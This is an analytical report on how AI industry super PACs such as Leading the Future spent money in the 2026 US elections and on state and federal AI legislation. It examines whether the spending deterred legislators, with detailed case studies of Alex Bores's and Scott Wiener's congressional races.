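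| Early 2026 | Utah's AI transparency bill fails | After | The White House |
| June 2026 | House Democrats reject a draft preemption bill | After | Unions and consumer groups |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill, with only Tillis voting to keep it. Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. A compromise had just collapsed, the moratorium was certain to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it. Many of the 99 were open to a different version, and Republicans had started looking for one by November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

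Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the industry still needed Congress to override them.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

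A Democrat had now put her name to preemption, which could be a sign of yielding, but the terms had also moved a long way towards supporters of regulation. The 2025 moratorium offered ten years of preemption and no federal safety rules in return, whereas the new draft offered three years and regular audits. This looks more like an attempt to win Democratic votes with policy concessions than a result of frightening Democrats. By September, dozens of AI bills were before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

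Leading the Future's spending had not produced the law the group most wanted, federal preemption of state AI laws. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a super PAC could frighten many senators and still lose. Blocking a state law is much easier, since a governor can veto it and a committee chair can often let it die. If the threat of election spending works, it should work better at blocking new state laws than at getting preemption through Congress.

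### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law after the threat of super PAC spending was public. Meta announced its California super PAC a day after Leading the Future's launch, according to *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025). The legislature passed the bill less than three weeks later, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it before the end of September.

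By then the industry had already won its largest concessions. In 2024 the legislature had passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill, also by Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all fought it, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 took a narrower approach based on disclosure, which an expert group appointed by Newsom had recommended and Anthropic supported. Legislators who had worked on it for months would have looked foolish abandoning it in the last two weeks. Its passage shows that a new threat did not stop a nearly finished bill, but is weaker evidence about whether anyone would have started a stronger one.

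New York's RAISE Act is a more plausible case of yielding. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before the launch, banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it in December. The final law omits the ban and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts.

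Between those dates, Leading the Future launched and named Alex Bores, the bill's author, as a target. Hochul was also preparing for re-election in 2026, so she had a reason to avoid annoying a group with $100 million to spend.

Hochul had other reasons to weaken the bill. AI companies had lobbied against it, Trump had just ordered his lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and matching California's law made it easier to answer the complaint that every state was writing its own rules. New York governors also routinely demand changes before signing bills. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, California's SB 1047, a year before Leading the Future existed. If ordinary lobbying could defeat that bill, it could also have reduced the fines in New York's. Hochul could have vetoed New York's bill, but she kept some provisions that go further than California's law, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting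 incidents.

The launch date does not fully distinguish between these explanations. Andreessen Horowitz had helped to fund Fairshake since 2023, so an alert governor could have worried about an AI version before anyone announced one. Some of the concessions made before the launch could therefore also have been partly a response to that threat, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### Bills that fail in the states

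Most state AI bills fail regardless of what super PACs do. Jenkins reported that the consultancy MultiState tracked nearly 1,100 of them in 2025, while the law firm Orrick listed only 163 state laws with any direct or indirect bearing on AI, including laws from earlier years. A count of the bills that legislators weakened or dropped in 2026 would therefore not show, on its own, that they feared the super PACs. We would need to compare those bills with similar ones from before the threat or from states that the super PACs ignored.

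In September 2025, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, joined the Vermont Democrat Monique Priestley to lead a national task force on state AI policy. In a joint statement, they said America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses." The new super PACs had not silenced either of them. Fiefia then sponsored a bill to make large AI developers publish safety and child protection plans. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leaders that it opposed the bill and thought it could not be fixed, and the bill did not pass.

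Utah's Republican legislature dropped an AI bill after industry super PACs had threatened state legislators, but that threat may not have been the reason. Utah's Republicans had also just heard directly from a president of their own party, who could endorse a primary challenger without spending anything.

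## What the AI industry's super PACs spent in 2026, and who won

Leading the Future named Alex Bores as a target in November 2025. According to an article carried by Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, it also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who played political games with AI. Over the next year it opposed candidates much less than this suggested, and spent most of its money supporting candidates, many of them favourites. It ended the elections with just over $20 million in the bank.

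### Where the money went

By late November 2026, the network's super PACs had made $37.3 million in independent expenditures. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent over $8.1 million against Bores, about $10 million on the general election, and $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. If all the money for Graham counts as general-election spending, roughly $5 million went to other general-election races and roughly $19 million went to races other than Bores's before the general election.

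| Leading the Future's spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores, in a primary | $8.1 million | 22% |
| Other primaries | About $19 million | 51% |
| For Graham, in South Carolina | $4.8 million | 13% |
| Other general-election races | About $5 million | 14% |

News reports more often give a larger figure, which covers both sides of the fight over regulation. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, less than half of it from Leading the Future. In late June, Fortune (2026) put spending at $22 million by groups that want light regulation and nearly $28 million by groups that want more safeguards.

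White also sorted the $79 million by the party it helped, and by whether a group praised a candidate or attacked that candidate's opponent.

| Party helped | Supporting its candidates | Opposing their opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $35.7 million | $14.5 million | $50.2 million |
| Republicans | $28.0 million | $0.8 million | $28.8 million |

The lean towards Democrats comes almost entirely from one race. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign filings for The Intercept, found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, who was running in a Democratic primary. Without that money, the Democratic total would be $28.9 million, almost equal to the Republican total. Leading the Future had also budgeted $20 million each for its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission.

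Only $15.3 million of the $79 million, or 19 percent, paid for attacks, and over half of that went to attacks on Bores. Even if Leading the Future had paid for all the attacks, it would have spent at least $22 million of its $37.3 million supporting candidates.

Part of the network's spending is hard to trace. Sledge found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules, which require committees to report whom they pay. If a committee pays a new company that then pays someone else, the public record shows only the company's name. The allegation is unproven, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The complaint concerns who profited from the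 spending more than which candidates it helped, because super PACs must separately report which candidate each independent expenditure supports or opposes.

### Meta's money in the states

One of Meta's groups spent over $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including comptroller and seats in the Legislature, according to the Texas Tribune. Meta owns data centres in the state, and the leaders of both chambers have made regulating data centres a priority for 2027. Nationwide, over $20 million had gone into state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google, as Jenkins reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

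Candidates and committees in state races file their reports with state agencies rather than the FEC, so a national record of Meta's wins and losses is harder to compile than the one White compiled for Congress. Such a record would also be little help in judging whether legislators fear the spending. A better test would be whether Texas legislators who expected strict rules for data centres in early 2026 still vote for them in 2027, and whether those who received help from Meta's group vote differently from the rest.

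### Early primaries

In Leading the Future's first elections, in March 2026, three Republicans won House primaries after the network spent at least $500,000 supporting each of them. Two were in Texas and one was in North Carolina. All three seats leaned Republican, so Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) treated their election in November as all but guaranteed. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it was proud to support candidates who would be "champions for innovation in Congress."

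American Mission's money probably mattered most to Chris Gober, a lawyer running for an open seat around Austin. The group spent about $747,000 on him, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. It also spent $511,000 to help Jessica Steinmann, who won the primary for a nearby seat, but Donald Trump's endorsement may have helped her more.

In a third open Texas seat, American Mission stayed out of the first round. After Tom Sell finished first with 40 percent of the vote, more than twice any other candidate's share, the group spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff. Think Big later also backed a front-runner in Massachusetts, spending over $700,000 to support Dan Koh in a House primary he already led by 15 to 20 points.

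Leading the Future had a harder time in the Illinois primaries, two weeks after those in Texas. It supported two former members of Congress seeking to return, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean. Jackson lost despite more than $1 million in support. Bean won, according to Particle News, but the crypto network Fairshake also claimed her victory, so it is unclear how much credit either group deserves. La Shawn Ford, who won his House primary despite heavy crypto spending against him, had supported state bills to regulate both AI and crypto (Fortune, 2026). His win suggests that a candidate with a record of supporting AI regulation can survive heavy opposition spending, though in his case the money came from the crypto industry.

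These primaries were mostly in open seats, where the winner may stay in Congress for decades. A group that helps elect the winner gets a reliable vote without threatening anybody. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune that "the strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center, thought the spending would have a wider effect, because policymakers who had received none of the groups' money "may be afraid of making them angry."

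Both could be right. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a group threatens a candidate by offering to fund her opponent, so money spent supporting Gober could frighten candidates elsewhere, but only if they believed American Mission chose him because it disliked his rivals' positions on AI. When several candidates in a Republican primary favour light regulation, those who lose to the group's choice learn little about what they should have said.

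### Advertisements about everything else

Neither side told voters much about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention it. American Mission promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China". In its television advertisement for Steinmann, the group promised that she would advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable. Public First's groups also left AI out of some of their advertisements.

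The Texas Tribune linked this silence to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby. The silence also limits what the industry can learn from its victories, because a Republican who wins as a "MAGA warrior" has not shown that voters accept light regulation of AI.

Super PACs report their spending to the FEC, so other politicians can see who paid for an advertisement even if it doesn't mention AI. Leaving AI out doesn't necessarily weaken the threat to those politicians, and it lets the group avoid an argument with voters that it might lose.

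The candidates' opponents could also see who had paid. Laurie Buckhout won her Republican primary in North Carolina with $500,000 from Leading the Future, and Democrats then ran an advertisement attacking her for that support, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). In the earlier worked example, the group's help was worth s points to a candidate who adopted its position. If accepting that help gives the candidate's opponent something to attack, s falls, which weakens both the group's offer of help and its threat to help someone else.

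Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding the industry to account. It had found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group has an interest in a high count, and its broad definition included advertisements about tax breaks for Meta and governors' links to Elon Musk. Even so, candidates were willing to criticise the industry in public. After the New York primaries in June, Axios described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

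### Few contested races in November

After the summer, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge compared their spending with independent ratings of how competitive each race was and found that only 5 percent of their direct expenditures went to contested general-election races. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly in races whose outcome was in doubt. But for the general election, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million by 26 October, mainly in safe seats.

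White found that 72 percent of the money went to competitive races, which seems to contradict this, but her figure is little guide to how the AI groups behaved in November. It includes primaries and combines AI with crypto, which spent twice as much. Fairshake and its allies put $64 million into Ohio's Senate race alone.

The 5 percent figure also dates from the week before the election. The $4.8 million for Graham is 6 percent of the $79 million that the AI groups had spent by election day, so either some of it came after Sledge's count or the raters did not think her race was close. The second possibility matters more for deterrence, because the network's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November may have begun as support for an incumbent who seemed safe.

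Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the expansion of data centres. If he is right, the groups held back because they feared that AI money would hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Leading the Future had $34 million across its committees in late October, so it did not hold back for lack of money. It may also have stayed out of close races to avoid making enemies in either party, because it needs votes from both to pass a national law. Under either explanation, a candidate in a close race who favoured regulation had little reason to expect an attack in 2026.

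### Why supporting favourites frightens few people

Like Fairshake, the AI groups could gain access and raise their success rate by supporting likely winners. White calls this buying or rewarding loyalty, and she found that the main AI and crypto networks supported no underdogs.

Supporting candidates who are already likely to win doesn't make it more dangerous to oppose the industry. If a super PAC spends $500,000 on a favourite who wins by 20 points, her opponent would have lost anyway, and observers have no reason to think her views on AI made the difference. To frighten other candidates, a super PAC has to hurt someone who could have won. That costs more and might fail, but it shows other candidates what could happen to them.

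A group that always backs the favourite may even reassure critics who hold secure seats, as Fairshake did when it mostly left Elizabeth Warren alone in 2024. Candidates in crowded primaries are still at risk, because there may be no clear favourite and a group can choose whom to oppose before voters have made up their minds.

### How many candidates did the industry attack over AI?

Deterrence depends heavily on how many candidates the super PACs opposed for supporting AI regulation, and that number seems to be very small. FEC filings record how much a group spent against a candidate but not why, and the advertisements rarely make the reason clear. Based on Leading the Future's public statements, the clear case among candidates for Congress is Bores, whom the group promised to stop because of his AI safety law.

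White's totals give a rough upper limit on the number of other candidates attacked for supporting AI regulation. Of the $15.3 million in attack spending, $8.1 million went to attacks on Bores. That leaves $7.2 million, some of it from groups that support regulation. If a serious attack costs at least $1 million, $7.2 million would pay for no more than seven. The true number was probably well below that, and may have been zero.

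If the industry attacked eight candidates, a generous estimate, and all eight were among the 136 campaigns in Tech Oversight's count, a candidate who criticised the industry had about a 6 percent chance of being attacked. In the earlier example of a close race, an attack reduced a candidate's chance of winning by eight percentage points, so the risk of being attacked would reduce her chance by about half a point on average. Giving up a popular position could easily reduce it by more.

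This average combines candidates who face very different risks. A Democrat who mentions data centres in an October advertisement faces almost no risk, while someone who writes an AI law and then runs in an open primary may face a large one. Fear could still discourage legislators from writing such laws, even as criticism of technology companies becomes routine in campaigns.

Many candidates criticised the AI industry, and Leading the Future let most of them do so without a response. This weakens the explanation that it attacked few candidates because its threat had already deterred most of the others. In the chain-store model, a company that shares a market with a competitor even once loses its reputation for toughness. The network can still argue that it only threatened candidates for supporting AI laws it opposed, not for complaining about electricity bills or billionaires. But it had promised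 to oppose candidates across the country, and others can now compare that promise with what it did.

### South Carolina and the national swing

Darline Graham's defeat was the network's most expensive failure in November. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre plans than about the cost of living. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) called the result one of the most shocking of the night.

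Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support from AI money, though the spending probably did not cause her loss. Sides and colleagues estimate that each extra vote in a Senate race costs $200, so $4.8 million would gain about 24,000 votes. That is about 1.4 percent of the roughly 1.7 million people who voted in the state's 2022 midterms, an advantage that a bad year for her party could easily erase.

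Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). On the day after the election, 33 Democrats had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least ten points, according to *Election Night 2026* (The Bench, 2026), a memo from a group that supports Democratic candidates. The results were also a little over four points better for Democrats than public polling had suggested (Yglesias, 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*). A group choosing seats in October that looked safe for Republicans could not have known how vulnerable some of them were.

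*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) tallied the closest races and found that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, as Stan relates. This is the best evidence that the swing mattered more than AI. If voters had been punishing opposition to AI regulation, Public First's Republicans, who were on the other side of the issue, should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. There were too few close races to rule out some difference, but there is no sign of a large one.

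Newsweek, which had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, took a different view of the election. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, but this means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. It also classed 60 percent of the five Republican Senate incumbents who lost as boosters, or three, though only two had booster scores. It apparently counted Graham as the third because of the donations she attracted.

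Its scores are more useful for separating AI regulation from data centres, two issues that campaigns often mixed together. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety and regulation but differed sharply on data centres. Graham's opponent attacked her over data centres, and on the same night voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those results give politicians a reason not to support data centres, but they are much weaker evidence that promising to audit AI models would win a candidate votes.

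White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million supporting the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. About $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, so the losses were mostly Fairshake's. Leading the Future lost less in November because it had less money at stake.

The network said it was building for the long term. In the summer, Hunt told Axios in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* that its money would help it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." Spending on safe seats is reasonable for that purpose, because the winners are likely to stay in Congress and may later lead committees. But the new members are junior, and many belong to a party that has just lost its majority. Public First, whose own fundraising benefits from the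 claim, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

### The donors pull back

By then, some of the donors whose money had made the threat believable had lost interest in it. Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. In February, it told the *New York Times* that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a message that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes the message, which the *Times* obtained and reported on 30 September.

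Employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. In May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Ten days before his message to staff, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

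Brockman changed his mind by June at the latest, but candidates did not learn of it until most of the year's primaries were over. They spent the summer facing a group that seemed to have another $25 million coming. Anyone deciding whether to run in 2028 can know that one of the network's two main sources of money has stopped giving, and that the head of the company most closely associated with the network has said such spending fails.

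Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, two-thirds of what the lead super PAC raised, is still a donor and could replace the Brockmans' missing gift by itself. The network's remaining $20 million would also pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Future candidates therefore have more reason to doubt whether the donors would still think an attack worth the money than whether the network could afford one.

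## Two authors of state AI laws who ran for Congress: Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote the New York and California laws on frontier AI, both ran in 2026 for open House seats in heavily Democratic cities. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, who lost a close primary in Manhattan. No AI industry group is on record as spending against Wiener, who won in San Francisco. Other factors better explain both results than the industry's money does.

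### How Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores worked at Palantir, a data analytics company, before he became a state legislator. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than thirty years in the House. The district, New York's 12th, runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

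Bores (2026) recalled in *The Nation* that he got a call on 16 November telling him that an AI super PAC, Leading the Future, had named him its main enemy and pledged to spend "millions" against him. The super PAC's heads made the threat public the next morning. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. Three weeks after the call, the super PAC raised the figure to at least $10 million.

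Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the announcement may have been partly a warning to her. According to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and had dropped a requirement for outside safety audits because the industry would not accept it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, later described Leading the Future's message as a warning not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. Attacking Bores was an odd way to send other legislators that message, because he had asked for the industry's input and made a large concession.

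After Hochul weakened the bill, Leading the Future came to support the final law. But it continued to oppose Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. A legislator could reasonably conclude that the industry would punish her for her first draft even if she later compromised.

### Advertisements about immigration raids

In its first advertisement, the network warned that AI laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, then turned to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose raids were dominating the news that winter. In a digital advertisement, it told viewers that Bores's tech company worked for ICE.

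Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, did not claim that this had much to do with AI. He said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that ICE would be a "potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the network would run whatever campaign was most effective. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors.

Adam Billen of Encode AI thought the two advertisements worked together, the first showing politicians that regulating AI had angered the network and the second showing how much damage the network could do. This explanation fits the network's actions better than a simple wish to persuade Manhattan voters. An advertisement about a patchwork of state laws was unlikely to turn many Democrats against Bores, but legislators in other states would have understood it.

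### A campaign about AI

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who was urging people to donate to Bores, expected him to say little about AI, because few voters were likely to choose a candidate based on it. Leading the Future's attack changed that, and by April 2026 Neyman thought AI had arguably become Bores's main issue. National newspapers and magazines had written about the billionaires trying to stop him, and he had discussed his AI policies on Ezra Klein's podcast. House candidates rarely get this much attention. If Leading the Future wanted Bores to talk less about regulation, the attack had the opposite effect.

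Bores used the money as evidence for his argument. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he called the network's $100 million a venture capital investment by people who stood to gain trillions if nobody regulated them. He told voters that the race would decide whether anyone could regulate AI at all. On the day of the announcement, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which favoured regulation, congratulated Bores on becoming the first target and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

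### Micah Lasher and the rest of the field

Eight candidates ran, including Nina Schwalbe and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Donald Trump. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was the best known at the start. By April, Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway led in polls, fundraising and press attention, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*.

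Micah Lasher, who served with Bores in the State Assembly, was the party establishment's candidate. Nadler endorsed him in February, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate. City & State (2026) found that he raised a larger share of his money from the district, the city and the state than the three other campaigns it examined. Lasher's side joked that it would be crushed in Berkeley, the Californian city where many AI safety researchers live. Bores had progressive support, including from Our Revolution, a group founded by Bernie Sanders.

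Lasher also supported regulating AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, Axios reported. The candidates argued about big tech in a debate on 4 June (Izaguirre, 2026), but Democrats could vote for either of the two front-runners and still be backing a supporter of AI regulation.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. Schlossberg got 10 percent, and Schwalbe and Conway were in single digits, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

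### How much each side spent

Think Big spent just over $8.1 million against Bores, less than the $10 million the network had promised. Reports of spending in support of him vary much more because they cover different groups and dates.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 | The two main networks | Bloomberg Government |
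| Early June 2026 | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | All AI groups | Transformer |
| Whole primary | $8.1 million | $13.1 million | The two main networks | Sledge |
| Whole primary | $8 million | $19 million | All AI groups | Rogelberg |

The $13.1 million covers only Public First. It is the $21.3 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent on the race, minus Think Big's share. The other $6 million or so in pro-Bores spending came from groups such as Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Michigan Public's figure of more than $15 million combines spending on both sides and dates from a few days before the vote.

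Rogelberg's headline oversimplifies by attributing all $27 million to Anthropic and OpenAI. Larsen made his fortune at Ripple, and OpenAI itself was not among Leading the Future's donors. The companies' employees did not all agree with their bosses. By early June, Transformer had recorded $57,500 in donations to Bores's campaign from OpenAI employees and $186,000 from Anthropic employees.

Public First entered the race only after Think Big had spent over $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Most of its money arrived very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, reported spending a total of $3.9 million on the race by 9 June in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). If the PAC paid for all of the network's support, it spent over $9 million in the last two weeks. Axios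 reported that the PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First's nonprofit during that quarter.

### Did the attacks cost Bores the seat?

Considered alone, the $8.1 million spent attacking Bores could have decided the race. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said Bores came within a few thousand votes, which would fit a margin of 4,000 on a turnout of about 100,000. If the attacks turned 2,500 people against Bores, and 1,500 of them voted for Lasher instead, then without the attacks Bores would have had 2,500 more votes and Lasher 1,500 fewer, enough for a tie. At the earlier rough estimate of $1,250 per vote in a House primary, $8.1 million would move about 6,500 votes.

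But the same estimate implies that $19 million gained Bores about 15,000 votes. Late advertising in a saturated market probably achieved much less than the estimate implies, and so did some of Think Big's advertising. Even so, the AI money as a whole is more likely to have helped Bores than hurt him. Bloomberg's $10 million roughly evened the spending by bringing the total spent against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million.

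Much of the pro-Bores money was also a response to the attack. If Leading the Future had ignored him, he would have avoided the advertisements about ICE, but he would have missed most of the national coverage and probably much of the $19 million. Public First might still have helped him because he wrote a major AI law, but it would have had less reason to spend so much.

Calvin argued that the backlash had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to the edge of victory. This overstates the evidence, because Bores might have risen anyway. In a field of eight, a little-known state legislator will usually start in single digits, and one or two candidates rise as voters learn about them. Calvin's organisation also campaigns for AI safety laws, so it has an interest in showing that the industry's attacks backfire.

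Neyman made a more modest version of the argument. In October he had given Bores a 20 percent chance of winning, and in April he raised this to 30 percent, which matched the prediction markets. He attributed the change to several small developments, but thought the attacks had improved Bores's chances on balance because they brought him favourable coverage. He still considered Lasher the favourite, at 55 percent.

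That forecast gave the losing candidate a three in ten chance against a favourite who had the incumbent's endorsement and a billionaire's money, so the loss is weak evidence about the effect of the industry's spending. The spending may have helped or hurt the candidate slightly, but one election isn't enough to tell which.

When Katie Porter lost in 2024, Vlasto thanked her for giving Fairshake credit. When Bores lost, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. The network may also have seen little to celebrate, since it had spent $8.1 million and the seat had gone to another sponsor of Bores's AI law.

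### Would officials be frightened anyway?

Neyman thought that Leading the Future could deter other officials without hurting Bores's chances. Bores was an underdog when the network chose him, so he would probably lose anyway. The network could then take credit for his defeat, and other officials would avoid AI safety for fear of the same treatment. On this view, an attack can be worth the money even if it makes its target slightly more likely to win. Molly White also told Michigan Public that the point was to send a message to other candidates, since one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law.

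Neyman added that officials would react very differently to a one-point loss than to a one-point win, though they would be wrong to do so. Suppose an official thinks such attacks are equally likely to hurt or help their target, and that Bores had a 25 percent chance of winning if they hurt and a 35 percent chance if they helped. After seeing him lose, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the attacks hurt from 50 percent to 54 percent. Had he won, she should have lowered it to 42 percent. Neither result should change her plans much.

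One reply to Neyman was that politicians and their advisers have strong reasons to get this right, so a strategy that depends on them getting it wrong repeatedly looks fragile. It might fail if enough respected commentators explained that the attacks had helped Bores.

The reply is right about the incentives, but a politician who wants to judge correctly whether the attacks work still needs good evidence. She sees only a handful of races like this in a decade, and many factors affect each result. Losing an election would be much worse for her than dropping an AI bill, so it can be rational for her to act as if the attacks work even when she suspects they don't. The attacks are also unpleasant to live through, even if they don't hurt her chances.

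Porter's defeat supports Neyman's argument. Fairshake's money almost certainly did not cause her defeat, but many politicians believed it did, even though they had incentives to understand why she lost.

The story of Bores's defeat was harder to simplify because nobody with an interest in the race clearly told politicians that the industry had beaten him. His allies said the attacks had helped him, the network barely commented, and the winner promised to regulate AI. AI groups also spent more than twice as much to help Bores as Think Big spent against him.

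The reply has some support. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate. He had campaigned against AI super PACs and promised to keep working on AI policy. Sledge suggested that the New York primary had pushed the industry out of public view, which is the opposite of what a successful warning should do. But an opinion writer for Common Dreams feared that the industry's approach might be working, and two months before the vote Neyman had heard the same from friends in AI policy in Washington.

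Public statements are a poor test of his claim, though, because frightened politicians usually won't admit it. The number and strength of the AI bills state legislators sponsor in 2027 will be a better test.

### Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco

Wiener ran for the seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had held since 1987. Judging only by his record, he was a better target than Bores, because he had written both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed.

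Citation Needed lists no AI or crypto committee that spent against Wiener. Abundant Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives, spent $1.26 million supporting him and $919,000 opposing Connie Chan, his rival in the general election. His campaign also received $24,700 from a group of companies, including OpenAI and Meta, and their executives.

This was probably not a reward for his work on AI. The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026) identified two of Abundant Future's main donors as Larsen, who gave $100,000, and Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who gave $25,000. Both had long supported Wiener's efforts to get more housing built and, like him, opposed two wealth taxes. They differed on AI. Larsen supported candidates who wanted regulation and was planning to spend millions on Bores, while one of Wiener's AI bills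 had angered Tan.

The attacks on Wiener's AI record came from his left. Saikat Chakrabarti, a co-founder of the progressive group Justice Democrats, wanted to turn struggling AI companies into public utilities. In April he accused Wiener of meeting AI lobbyists and then weakening SB 53 by narrowing its whistleblower protections and cutting its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In a post quoted by New India Abroad, he called the super PAC Wiener's "reward". By late April, Abundant Future had spent $136,000 against Chakrabarti. CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates* (2026) lists no other outside spending on the race.

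Wiener was slow to make AI part of his campaign. That month, he declined to give a local news site his plans for technology policy, though both of his main rivals did, according to OccupySF's *What do S.F. congressional candidates think about tech, AI, and crypto?* (2026). Front-runners often avoid detailed promises, so his refusal isn't clear evidence that he feared the industry, and he soon began to campaign on AI.

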